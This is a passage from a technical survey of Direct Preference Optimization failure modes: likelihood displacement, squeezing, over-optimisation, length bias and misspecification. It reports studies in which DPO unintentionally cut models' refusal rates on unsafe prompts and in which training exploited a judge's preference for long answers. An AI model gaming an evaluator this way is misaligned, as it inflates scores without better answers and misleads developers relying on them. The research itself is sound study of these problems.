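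After DPO on these pairs, the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 74.4% to 33.4% on the training prompts, and that of Gemma-2B-IT fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. Safety training often makes a model less helpful, but these models got worse at refusing, which was the only goal of their training.

For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. These pairs resemble the preference for "No" over "Never". The update makes the dispreferred refusal less likely and, because the refusals have similar embeddings, makes refusals in general less likely. Training only on pairs of refusals reduced refusal rates, but so did training only on pairs of non-refusals.

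The models had written both responses in every pair themselves, so on-policy data did not prevent the failure.

### The squeezing effect

In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) ran DPO on small Pythia and Qwen models and tracked the likelihood of many kinds of text besides the training pairs, including rewordings of both responses, answers to other questions and random sentences. Nothing they tracked became more likely, so they asked what other text had gained the lost probability.

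When training lowers a token's probability, the gradient step lowers that token's logit and raises every other token's logit in proportion to its current probability, so the logit of the most likely of the other tokens rises the most. The table shows one such step, with a step size of 1, for four possible tokens.

| Token | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
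| B | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.01 |

Pushing down A, the most likely token, raises the probability of all the others. Pushing down D, which had almost no probability to begin with, instead moved 0.10 to A, nearly all of it from B and C. Ren and Sutherland call this the *squeezing effect*. It is strongest when the model already gives the dispreferred response a low probability, which is common when another model wrote it.

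To check this in language models, Ren and Sutherland measured the probability of the top-ranked next token at each position of the preferred response. The total log probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes of DPO, whereas SFT had raised the log probability of the preferred responses from −130 to −90. The tokens that a model already favours do not necessarily form a good answer. Ren and Sutherland suggest that the concentration of probability on these tokens explains why some models repeat phrases after DPO.

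Later papers have refined this explanation. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle images and text, attributes the problem to "easy negatives", dispreferred responses that already have a low probability under the model but still produce a large, noisy gradient. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) finds that lowering the probability of responses makes errors grow quickly in the directions where the loss curves most steeply.

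### The 3D-properties

*3D-Properties* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2024) describes a sequence of three events. The probability of the dispreferred response drops drastically. Training then degrades into merely suppressing that response, and probability disperses onto responses outside the dataset.

Their argument compares how sensitive the loss is to the two probabilities:

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}=-\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}$$

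If the preferred response has a probability of 0.1 and the dispreferred one 0.001, the loss is 100 times as sensitive to a small change in the dispreferred probability as to the same change in the preferred one. With β below 1, the sensitivity to the dispreferred probability grows without limit as that probability approaches zero, while the sensitivity to the preferred probability falls towards zero.

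This ratio does not prove that training ends up only suppressing the dispreferred response, because training adjusts weights, not probabilities directly. A given change in a logit changes a small probability by a proportionally small amount, which offsets the loss's steeper slope at small probabilities. With respect to the log probabilities, the DPO gradient has the same magnitude for both responses.

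In an experiment on a small network with 4 prompts and 10 responses, the preferred responses first gained probability, then lost it to responses that weren't in any preference pair. This loss was mild when both responses in a pair started out fairly likely.

Yan and colleagues then trained two Baichuan2 models on mathematics problems. They sampled the on-policy responses from the models themselves. For the external responses, they used the dataset's solutions as the preferred ones and responses from Qwen1.5-7B as the dispreferred ones. The table shows the share of test answers that GPT-4 gave full marks.

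| Preferred response | Dispreferred response | 13B model | 33B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | – | 32.2% | 44.5% |
| Own sample | Own sample | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| External | Own sample | 32.9% | 44.2% |
| Own sample | External | 28.3% | 44.5% |
| External | External | 26.8% | 46.6% |

The smaller model's results fit the prediction well, since both settings with an external dispreferred response left the model worse than before. The larger model's results fit less well, because using two external responses worked better than using either mixture.

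### Differential information

Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, argue that displacement can be part of learning the right policy. They look at the ratio between the trained policy and the reference policy, scaled to sum to one:

$$q(y)=\frac{\pi(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\sum_{y'}\pi(y')/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y')}$$

This distribution represents what the policy has to learn. Its entropy, or spread, is low if the update favours a few responses and high if it favours many. Won and colleagues claim that learning a high-entropy q smooths the policy by moving probability from its peaks to a wider range of responses. Developers commonly fine-tune the reference policy on the preferred responses, so these often lie near the peaks and smoothing makes them less likely.

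They expect q to have high entropy when preferences depend on many things at once, such as style, helpfulness and safety. For a Mistral 7B model on UltraFeedback, they estimated an entropy of 464 to 696 nats for q, depending on β, compared with 375 for the reference policy. Preferred responses also became less likely during DPO on this dataset. However, these estimates are for q, not the trained policy, and the argument that a high-entropy q leads to a smoother policy is qualitative.

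### Where the explanations conflict

The squeezing effect concentrates probability on what the model already favours, while smoothing spreads it out. The two effects cannot describe the same training run, but they may describe different ones. Ren and Sutherland assume that the training responses are unlikely under the policy, and they trained small models for many passes. Won and colleagues assume that the preferred responses are already likely. Measuring the policy's own entropy before and after DPO would directly distinguish the two effects.

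A second dispute concerns whether squeezing can cause displacement at all. Ren and Sutherland proved the squeezing effect for a simple model with one-token responses and a fixed hidden embedding. Razin and colleagues proved that the preferred response cannot lose probability in that setting. The upward push on the preferred token cancels the squeeze, so the complete DPO update raises that token's logit, lowers the dispreferred token's by the same amount and leaves the others unchanged, as in the earlier four-response example.

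This objection is correct for single tokens but weaker for long responses. Once two responses diverge, the model predicts their next tokens from different text, so the upward and downward pushes act on different distributions and no longer cancel exactly. Squeezing may therefore still contribute. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that real training is more complicated than their model, and regard the two sets of conclusions as compatible.

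The accounts also differ on which pairs are dangerous. Ren and Sutherland, like Yan and colleagues, blame dispreferred responses that are unlikely under the policy, and so recommend on-policy data. In the embedding account, the danger comes from similar responses, regardless of their source. The refusal experiment shows that similarity can cause severe displacement even with on-policy pairs, though it does not show that unlikely responses are safe. A developer who samples both responses from the policy avoids unlikely responses but may increase the danger from similarity, since a model's own samples are often alike.

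### Repairs to the loss

The most direct repair adds a term that rewards the preferred response's own probability:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w)\sim D}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\big]$$

The added term is the SFT loss on the preferred responses, weighted by λ. With this term, a policy with log-ratios of −1 for the preferred response and −4 for the rejected one no longer scores the same as a policy with +1 and −2, because the first policy makes the preferred response less likely. In the refusal experiment, adding this term prevented the drop in refusal rates.

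DPO-Positive, from a 2024 paper by Pal and colleagues called *Smaug*, applies a penalty only when the preferred response falls below its reference probability. It changes the margin to

$$m=\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}-\lambda\max\!\Big(0,\;\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}\Big)\right]$$

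With the penalty weight λ at 5 and β at 0.1, log-ratios of +1 for the preferred response and −2 for the rejected one still give a margin of 0.3. Log-ratios of −1 and −4 now give −0.2 instead of 0.3, because the penalty applies when the preferred response is less likely than under the reference model. Pal and colleagues had found in controlled settings that training on pairs of responses that differ by only a few edits can cause this drop in likelihood.

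*DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) weakens the downward push on the dispreferred response by multiplying its implicit reward by a factor f between 0 and 1. With β = 0.1 and f = 0.8, log-ratios of +1 for the preferred response and −2 for the dispreferred one give a margin of 0.26, while −1 and −4 give 0.22. Standard DPO gives both pairs a margin of 0.3. Yan and colleagues' earlier Flex-DPO does much the same as DPO-Shift by using a smaller β for the dispreferred response.

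Yang and colleagues prove that the factor f involves a trade-off. Compared with a DPO step, a DPO-Shift step changes the preferred response's log probability by (1 − f) times a quantity that is positive when the gradients of the two responses point in similar directions. It also changes a smoothed measure of how often the policy orders pairs correctly, by (1 − f) times a second quantity that is usually negative. The first quantity was positive for 71.4% of the UltraFeedback test pairs, and the second was negative for 81.7%. With a smaller f, the preferred response therefore keeps more of its probability, but the policy learns the preference less well.

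The MT-Bench scores show the same trade-off:

| Training | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 5.64 | 5.88 |
| DPO | 6.51 | 6.88 |
| DPO-Shift, f = 0.5 | 6.12 | 6.15 |
| DPO-Shift, f = 0.8 | 6.73 | 6.87 |
| DPO-Shift, f = 0.95 | 6.44 | 6.88 |
| DPO-Shift, f rising from 0.95 to 1 | 6.52 | 7.04 |

Yang and colleagues tried 16 settings of DPO-Shift, which beat DPO in seven for Llama and three for Qwen. Picking the best of 16 settings on one benchmark overstates a method's performance, so the gain in quality is uncertain.

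The effect on displacement is much clearer. With f at 0.95, the Llama model had a perplexity of 4.5 on held-out preferred responses, compared with 19.0 after DPO. Perplexity is the inverse of the typical probability per token, so these figures correspond to about 22% and 5%. The lower perplexity shows only that the preferred responses are more likely, which is what the method was built to achieve, though Yang and colleagues present it as a sign of better output.

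Researchers were still proposing new losses in 2026. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) adds a term that conserves the total probability of the two responses in a pair. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL penalty with another divergence measure. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) separates three patterns that a single change may not fix equally well: a fall in the probability of both responses, a concentration on confident outputs, and a collapse of already unlikely responses.

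### Repairs to the data

Developers can also remove the pairs that cause displacement. In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores. DPO on these pairs raised refusal rates more than the added likelihood term did on the full dataset. Keeping up to 15% of pairs gave similar results, but refusal rates fell when they kept more.

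The filter mostly removed pairs with two refusals or two non-refusals. A developer could find those pairs from the judge's labels alone, so the experiment does not show that CHES is better than filtering by label. Xu and colleagues had in effect filtered by label in their safety experiment, and it made the model much safer but much less helpful.

General-purpose datasets also contain near-identical pairs. Yang and colleagues give an example from UltraFeedback in which the preferred answer to a reading question is "Dan, the protagonist, got a coke out of the cooler" and the dispreferred one is "Dan got coke out of the cooler". Razin and colleagues acknowledge that whether CHES filtering improves general instruction following is still an open question.

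The squeezing account suggests a less obvious fix, which is to run SFT on both the preferred and the dispreferred responses so that the dispreferred ones are no longer unlikely when DPO begins. Ren and Sutherland tried this and used two language models to compare the results with those of the usual procedure.

| Passes of DPO | Win rate, judged by ChatGPT | Win rate, judged by Claude 3 |
|---|---|---|
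| 0 | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| 2 | 65.2% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 54.3% |

Imitating the worse responses slightly harmed the model at first, as expected, but the model ended up better after DPO. The size of the benefit varied between judges.

### When displacement is harmless

The preferred response can rightly become less likely when both responses in a pair are worse than what the policy usually writes. Suppose the reference policy gives the preferred and dispreferred responses 10% each and a third response 80%. If their rewards are 0.5, 0 and 1 and β is 1, the exact RLHF optimum gives them 7%, 4% and 89%. The preferred response becomes less likely because the third has a higher reward.

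A long response is also only one of many ways to express the same content. Its probability can fall a lot without making the policy's answers worse, if other good answers become more likely. Razin and colleagues accept that displacement may often be harmless in general instruction following, since developers have used DPO successfully there. However, in Ren and Sutherland's experiments, rewordings of the preferred response lost probability faster than the response itself. They tracked only two rewordings per response, so others may have become more likely.

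Won and colleagues tested whether preventing displacement helps. They built DPO-PG, a variant that raises the preferred response's probability while lowering or maintaining the dispreferred one's, and trained Mistral 7B on two instruction datasets. On WildBench, a test of general instruction following, DPO-PG scored lower than DPO at all four values of β, whichever dataset it was trained on. On Arena-Hard, a similar test, it scored 24.0% when trained on one dataset, against 25.4% to 30.0% for DPO. When trained on the other, it scored 19.6%, within DPO's range of 18.5% to 23.4%. But DPO-PG did better than DPO on eight question-answering benchmarks covering factual knowledge, common sense and school mathematics.

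This difference between tasks makes sense because an open-ended request has many good answers, so probability that leaves one can easily move to another. A mathematics problem has few correct answers, and Razin and colleagues point out that almost any displacement is then catastrophic. This is how they interpret earlier reports that DPO lowered scores on mathematics and reasoning benchmarks. Displacement was also harmful in the refusal experiment, because the main alternative to refusing an unsafe request is complying with it.

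A developer therefore cannot tell from log probabilities alone whether displacement has harmed the model. Sampling responses from the trained policy and checking their quality is a more direct test. The same caution applies to the log-likelihoods in the cross-lingual study discussed later.

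## Over-optimisation: extreme margins, longer answers and weak generalisation

Continued DPO training often makes a model's answers worse while the loss on its preference pairs keeps falling. One reason is that β restrains the policy much less when the dataset is finite.

### An infinite margin at any β

Suppose 80% of people prefer one response to another. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward gap between the two is ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. With unlimited labels, the DPO loss is lowest when the margin equals that gap. But most pairs have only one label, so the loss keeps falling as the margin grows. Even with three labels, there is a 51% chance that all three favour the more popular response, and the loss then also keeps falling as the margin grows.

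Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues point out in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (2024) that the optimal policy then gives the losing response zero probability, whatever the value of β. The table shows this for a reference policy that produces each response half the time.

| Margin | DPO loss | Probability of losing response, β = 1 | Probability of losing response, β = 10 |
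|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 50% | 50% |
| 1.39 (correct) | 0.223 | 20% | 47% |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.7% | 38% |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 0.005% | 27% |
| 100 | about 10⁻⁴⁴ | about 10⁻⁴² % | 0.005% |

With a larger β, the policy has to move less to reach a given margin, but the loss is still lowest when the margin is infinite. The extreme policy also does poorly on the original RLHF objective. If the two responses have rewards of 1.39 and 0 and β is 1, the ideal 80/20 policy scores 0.92 on that objective. A policy that always gives the winning response scores 0.69, the same as the untrained 50/50 policy.

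A pair's weight in the gradient shrinks as its margin grows, so no training run reaches an infinite margin. How far the policy moves therefore depends on the learning rate and the number of passes through the data as well as on β.

A reward model trained on the same labels has the same problem in theory, since its loss is also lowest at an infinite reward gap. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF is less affected because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its scores finite so that the KL penalty can balance them. DPO lacks this protection because it doesn't train a separate reward model.

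### The finite target of IPO

Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), starts from a more general objective. The policy maximises the average of some function Ψ of the probability that its response beats another, minus the usual KL penalty. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, RLHF and DPO correspond to taking Ψ as the log odds. With log odds, raising a preference from 99% to 99.9% counts as much as raising one from 50% to 91%. IPO uses the probability itself, so the first improvement counts for 0.009 and the second for 0.41.

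For a preference pair, this leads to a squared loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}}=\Big(\Delta-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

As before, Δ is the change in the log odds between the two responses relative to the reference policy. With β at 0.1, IPO's target for Δ is 5, which multiplies the odds by 148. With β at 1, the target is 0.5, which multiplies them by 1.65. Going past the target raises the loss. If the reference policy is 50/50 and one response always wins, IPO's optimal policy gives the winner 99.3% of the time with β at 0.1, 62% with β at 1 and 51% with β at 10. IPO averages conflicting labels on a pair, so an 80/20 split gives an optimal Δ of 3 with β at 0.1.

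Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested the DPO and IPO losses on a problem with three possible responses, where A beat B, B beat C and A beat C. Over 18,000 updates, DPO converged to always giving A at every β they tried, while IPO stayed close to the reference policy when β was large. Each response had its own adjustable logit, and the paper has no experiments with language models.

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that, because IPO's target is fixed, a policy can have zero IPO loss on a pair and still give the dispreferred response a higher probability. This happens if the reference policy favours the dispreferred response by more than 1/(2β) in log probability. If β is 0.1 and the average token probability is 0.8, a preferred response 23 tokens longer than the dispreferred one starts that far behind. Such a ranking isn't always a mistake, because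 a policy with a KL penalty should keep some of the reference policy's tendencies.

### Win rates that rise and then fall

Over-optimisation was already known from RLHF. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a "gold" reward model in place of human labellers and trained a proxy reward model on its labels. They then optimised a policy against the proxy and found that too much optimisation could lower the gold score.

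DPO has no separate proxy, so it was unclear whether the same thing would happen. To find out, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries. They compared DPO, IPO and SLiC, whose loss is zero once the margin reaches 1. They used seven values of β for each loss and model size to cover a range of KL divergences. GPT-4 compared the resulting summaries with those in the dataset.

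For all three losses, the win rate first rose with KL divergence and then fell. Runs with a small β typically did best after only a quarter of the data, then got worse as the divergence kept growing. The smallest model began to decline almost at once. IPO over-optimised less and stayed closer to the reference policy. The largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. Each win rate came from 256 prompts, which gives a standard error of about three percentage points. The overall shape of the curves is therefore more reliable than small differences between them.

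IPO's advantage supports the argument about infinite margins. SLiC's results fit it less well, because SLiC performed much like DPO even though its loss stops widening a pair's margin once the margin reaches 1. Rafailov and colleagues instead argue that over-optimisation happens because all these losses allow probability to move to responses that aren't in the training data.

They also found that the curve from the RLHF study fitted their results well:

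$$\text{win rate}\approx d\,(a-b\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

Here a and b are constants fitted to the data. A quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the match is weak evidence that RLHF and DPO decline for the same reason.

Within each model size, neither the loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward on held-out pairs was clearly related to the win rate, so these usual training statistics did not indicate over-optimisation.

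Later work found the same pattern. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) reports that performance on the summarisation task peaked after training on 30–40% of the data. In *Ultra-DPO* (2026), He, Guo and colleagues trained a model with DPO on Anthropic's dialogue data. The model's accuracy on held-out pairs kept improving while its win rate over the reference policy rose and then fell.

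He and colleagues also ran RLHF on the same data, using the GRPO algorithm, and the reward and win rate improved together throughout the run. Performance might still have declined in a longer run, as it did in the RLHF experiments of 2022. At low KL divergences, DPO had a higher win rate than RLHF at the same divergence, so a developer who stops training early may lose little by choosing DPO.

Their proposed repair adds fresh samples to DPO and scores them with the policy's own implicit reward, minus a KL penalty. Both parts are multiples of the same log-ratio, so the gradient of the added term is proportional to

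$$(\beta_1-\beta_2)\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

where β₁ scales the implicit reward and β₂ the penalty. If β₂ is larger, the term is simply a KL penalty on fresh samples, like the one in HyPO. If β₁ is larger, it pushes the policy further from the reference policy. He and colleagues report that Ultra-DPO beats both DPO and several RLHF methods.

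### How length carries the margin

DPO can over-optimise by making answers longer, since tiny changes to many tokens can widen the margin. If training raises the log probability of every token in a pair by 0.01, a preferred response of 300 tokens has a log-ratio of +3 and a dispreferred one of 100 tokens has +1. With β at 0.1, the margin is 0.2, although the policy has learned nothing about which response is better. If the lengths were swapped, the same change would give a margin of −0.2.

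The update also affects when the policy ends a response. Each response finishes with an end token, and DPO pushes down the probability of that token in every dispreferred response, along with the other tokens. When the dispreferred responses are mostly the shorter ones, this probably trains the policy to continue at points where it would have stopped.

Human preference data favour long responses only slightly. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, measured the average lengths in two datasets:

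| Dataset | Preferred | Dispreferred |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic dialogue | 79.6 tokens | 75.7 tokens |
| Reddit summaries | 37.9 tokens | 35.2 tokens |

After DPO on these data, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model wrote answers about twice as long, on average, as those in the datasets. Smaller values of β, from 0.5 down to 0.05, gave longer answers.

Park and colleagues then compared the implicit reward of responses with their length. The two had little or no correlation on the dataset's own responses, but length explained 30–46% of the variance in implicit reward on responses that the trained policy had written. A check on held-out pairs from the same dataset would therefore not have revealed the problem.

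Their repair, R-DPO, subtracts a penalty of α per token from the reward in the RLHF objective. Repeating DPO's derivation with this penalty gives the loss

$$-\log\sigma\big(m+\alpha(|y_w|-|y_l|)\big)$$

With α at 0.01, a pair starts training with a weight of 0.27 instead of 0.5 if its preferred response is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one, and 0.73 if it is 100 tokens shorter. The policy therefore learns more from pairs in which the preferred response is shorter.

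R-DPO brought answer lengths close to those of the SFT model, with no statistically significant change in win rate. When answers were of similar length, R-DPO with a small β had win rates nearly 20% higher on dialogue and nearly 15% higher on summaries than DPO with β at 0.5.

Length may also explain part of the early peak in performance. On the dialogue data, DPO reached its highest win rate within the first tenth of a pass, when its answers were already almost twice as long as the SFT model's. R-DPO improved steadily over two passes and finished with a higher win rate, answers about half as long and less than 40% of the KL divergence. Park and colleagues suggest that DPO had quickly exploited GPT-4's known bias towards long answers and then learned little else.

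However, length cannot explain all of the decline. When Rafailov and colleagues added the same length penalty in their summarisation experiments, the win rate still rose and then fell, and the penalty may have made the fall worse. They also found that length explained more of the implicit reward in the smallest model than in the larger ones.

### SimPO and other length-normalised losses

Dividing each log-ratio by the number of tokens removes the effect in the example above, because both responses then have an average change of 0.01 and the margin is zero. Several recipes use this form of DPO. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small language model, gives the same reason for adopting it and sets β to 5, as *Olmo 3* does. (*When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) describes DPO as inherently length-normalised. That is not true of the standard loss, and the study itself used the normalised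 variant.)

*SimPO* (2024) goes further and drops the reference policy. If a_w and a_l are the average log probabilities per token of the preferred and dispreferred responses, its loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(a_w-a_l)-\gamma\big)$$

where γ is a target margin. Suppose the policy gives the tokens of the preferred response an average probability of 0.8 and those of the dispreferred response 0.7. Then a_w is −0.22 and a_l is −0.36. With β at 10 and γ at 0.5, the input to σ is 1.34 − 0.5 = 0.84 and the loss is 0.36, whatever the lengths of the responses.

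The reward in SimPO is the policy's average log probability per token, so a response with a higher reward is also more likely per token under the policy. DPO doesn't ensure this, because it rewards an increase in probability over the reference policy, and a response's probability can increase a lot and still be lower than that of the response it is compared with.

SimPO also saves memory because it doesn't need a reference model, though DPO can save that memory too if the reference probabilities are precomputed. SimPO's main disadvantage is that nothing in its loss keeps the policy near its starting point. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that SimPO can be less stable than DPO under aggressive training.

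Tests in *BA-DPO* (2026) suggest that length corrections are less reliable than the simple argument for them implies. The tests used MultiPref, a dataset with human labels. DPO made answers 96 tokens longer than the reference policy's for a model with 0.5 billion parameters, and 68 tokens longer for one with 8 billion. R-DPO removed 77–89% of this increase but overcorrected, so the policy favoured the shorter response in held-out pairs. SamPO, which counts the same number of tokens from each response, produced longer answers than DPO.

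It is hard to say which of these methods gave the best answers, because the judge's scores for the larger model rose with answer length without exception, from 4.9 for the reference policy to 6.7 for SamPO. DPO scored 6.5, and the paper's own method, which learns the size of its length correction during training, scored 6.1. That lower score could reflect worse answers or merely shorter ones. Longer answers are sometimes better, so the shortest output isn't necessarily the right target.

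*Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) found that adding length normalisation to its own variant of DPO significantly lowered scores on MT-Bench and Arena-Hard. The paper notes that normalisation effectively reduces β. The result of any test of normalisation therefore also depends on how well the developer has readjusted β.

*Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026) removed the normalisation from SimPO and measured win rates on AlpacaEval 2. In one setting the raw win rate was 38.2% and the length-corrected rate was 30.5%, which suggests that long answers had inflated the raw figure. In another setting the raw rate was 40.4% and the corrected rate was 42.4%, which shows no sign of inflation. How much normalisation matters seems to depend on the model and the data.

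### Ranking new responses

DPO's implicit reward can rank responses, as an explicit reward model does, but several studies, including *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024), found that it tends to rank new responses less accurately. This is surprising because the two kinds of model can start from the same language model and train on the same pairs with the same Bradley–Terry loss. The only difference is then that the explicit model computes its reward from the final hidden embedding, while the implicit one uses the probabilities of the individual tokens.

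In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) prove that an implicit reward model can learn to recognise good responses without learning to write them. This refutes one suggested explanation, that its task is harder because it must learn both. To rank every correct response above every incorrect one by a margin of δ, a policy never needs to raise the total probability of correct responses by more than a factor of exp(δ/β). With δ at 1 and β at 0.1, that factor is about 22,000. If correct responses start with a total probability of 10⁻¹⁹, the policy can rank them perfectly and still almost never write one.

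They confirmed this with a puzzle that is easy to check but hard to solve, which is to find a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. A 1-billion-parameter Pythia model trained as an implicit reward model could not generate any correct routes, but it told correct routes from incorrect ones with 99.3% accuracy on new networks, slightly better than the explicit model's 98.0%.

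Razin and colleagues trace the gap to the implicit model's dependence on particular tokens. Their clearest theorem considers one-token responses and holds the hidden embeddings fixed, so that training an implicit model changes only the unembeddings. The difference between two log probabilities is then

$$\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)=\langle W_{y_w}-W_{y_l},\,h\rangle$$

An update changes only the unembeddings of the two tokens in the training pair. Tokens that never appear in training keep their original unembeddings, so the model's accuracy on pairs of them stays at 50%. An explicit reward model can do better because it scores the response's hidden embedding. If "Yes" and "Sure" have similar embeddings, learning to reward one also raises the score of the other.

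When responses are longer and share tokens, models can do worse than chance. In a controlled test, Razin and colleagues trained four small models to prefer responses that agreed with a statement over responses that disagreed. They wrote four responses of each kind for training and tested the models on rewordings.

| Responses | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording, new prompts | 100% | 100% |
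| Reworded, training prompts | 100% | 2.2% |
| Reworded, new prompts | 100% | 1.9% |

The implicit models ranked almost every reworded pair the wrong way round. Training on only eight responses makes such a failure more likely, so the researchers also ran a more realistic test, training six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback. The explicit models were usually more accurate, both on the ordinary test set and on versions that GPT-4.1 had reworded or translated into French or Spanish.

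On mathematics and code, however, the implicit models did about as well as the explicit ones or better. The same contrast appeared when the training data were mathematical. The implicit reward is therefore weak specifically at recognising familiar content in different words.

This weakness also affects what a DPO-trained policy writes. The implicit reward is the log of the policy's probability for a response relative to the reference policy's, scaled by β, so a lower reward for a good rewording also means a lower relative probability of writing it. Still, the over-optimisation experiments showed that ranking accuracy is a poor guide to the quality of a policy's output. The ranking errors matter most directly when a developer uses the implicit reward to judge new responses, as Ultra-DPO does. An explicit reward model is safer for judging responses that express familiar content in new words.

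## When the model cannot represent the true reward

A real network has far fewer weights than there are possible responses, so there are some reward functions that no setting of the weights can represent. Statisticians call a model *misspecified* when none of its settings fits the process that produced the data. In *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee show that DPO then learns an approximation of the true reward that depends on how often each pair of responses appears in the data.

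### The closest reward the network can express

Each setting of the weights gives an implicit reward. With unlimited Bradley–Terry labels, minimising the DPO loss is the same as choosing, among the implicit rewards that the network can express, the one that minimises

$$\sum_{x,y,y'} n_{x,y,y'}\;\mathrm{KL}\Big(\sigma\big(r^*(x,y)-r^*(x,y')\big)\,\Big\|\,\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y)-\hat r_\theta(x,y')\big)\Big)$$

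Here r\* is the true reward and n is the number of times people compared the two responses. The KL term measures how far the predicted preference probability is from the true one.

If the network can express r\*, every term can be zero and the counts don't matter. Otherwise some errors are unavoidable, and the sum is smallest when they fall on pairs that people rarely compared. Gopalan and colleagues describe this as projecting the true reward onto the set of rewards the network can express, where the projection depends on the counts.

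### One weight and three responses

Their three-response example, mentioned earlier, has true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, which are equivalent to 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single weight θ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1. The reference policy has θ = 0, so it gives each response a probability of one third.

Up to a constant, the implicit rewards of responses 1, 2 and 3 are βθ, −βθ and 0. The true reward of response 1 is 1 higher than that of response 3, which requires βθ = 1. The true reward of response 2 is 2 higher than that of response 3, which requires βθ = −2, and 1 higher than that of response 1, which requires βθ = −0.5. No value of θ satisfies all three conditions.

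Suppose β is 5 and comparisons of responses 1 and 3 vastly outnumber the rest. DPO then settles near θ = 0.2, where the three responses have probabilities of about 0.40, 0.27 and 0.33. The best response has become less likely and the second-best more likely, and the expected reward has fallen from 1 to 0.94. This goes further than the usual likelihood displacement, because the policy has moved towards the worse of these two responses.

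RLHF with an accurate reward model would move the same policy the other way. For large β, its solution is approximately

$$\theta\approx\frac{1}{\beta}\,F^{-1}g$$

where g is the gradient of the expected reward at the reference policy, and F is the Fisher information, which measures how quickly the policy's distribution changes with θ. Here g is (1 − 2)/3 = −1/3 and F is 2/3, so θ is about −0.1 and the expected reward rises to 1.03. Solving the problem exactly gives θ = −0.11 and an expected reward of 1.04.

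The table shows how DPO's result depends on the mix of comparisons. The last column is calculated with the true reward.

| Comparisons in the data | θ | Probabilities of 1, 2, 3 | Expected reward | RLHF objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Only 1 with 3 | 0.20 | 0.40, 0.27, 0.33 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| 1 with 3 ten times as often as each other pair | 0.08 | 0.36, 0.31, 0.33 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
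| All pairs equally often | −0.09 | 0.31, 0.36, 0.33 | 1.03 | 1.02 |
| Only 1 with 2 | −0.10 | 0.30, 0.37, 0.33 | 1.03 | 1.02 |
| Only 2 with 3 | −0.40 | 0.21, 0.47, 0.32 | 1.16 | 0.90 |
| RLHF with the true reward | −0.11 | 0.30, 0.37, 0.33 | 1.04 | 1.02 |

When people compare every pair equally often, DPO does almost as well as RLHF. If they compare 1 with 3 about 3.6 times as often as each of the other pairs, DPO does not move the policy, and at higher ratios it moves the policy in the wrong direction. Comparing only 2 with 3 gives the highest expected reward, but the policy moves so far that it scores below the reference policy on the objective.

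Missing responses cannot explain the failure. The reference policy gives each of the three responses probability 1/3, so no policy can make a response more than three times as likely as the reference does, and global coverage holds with C = 3. Noise and the choice of optimiser cannot explain the failure either, because the labels are unlimited and the optimisation is exact.

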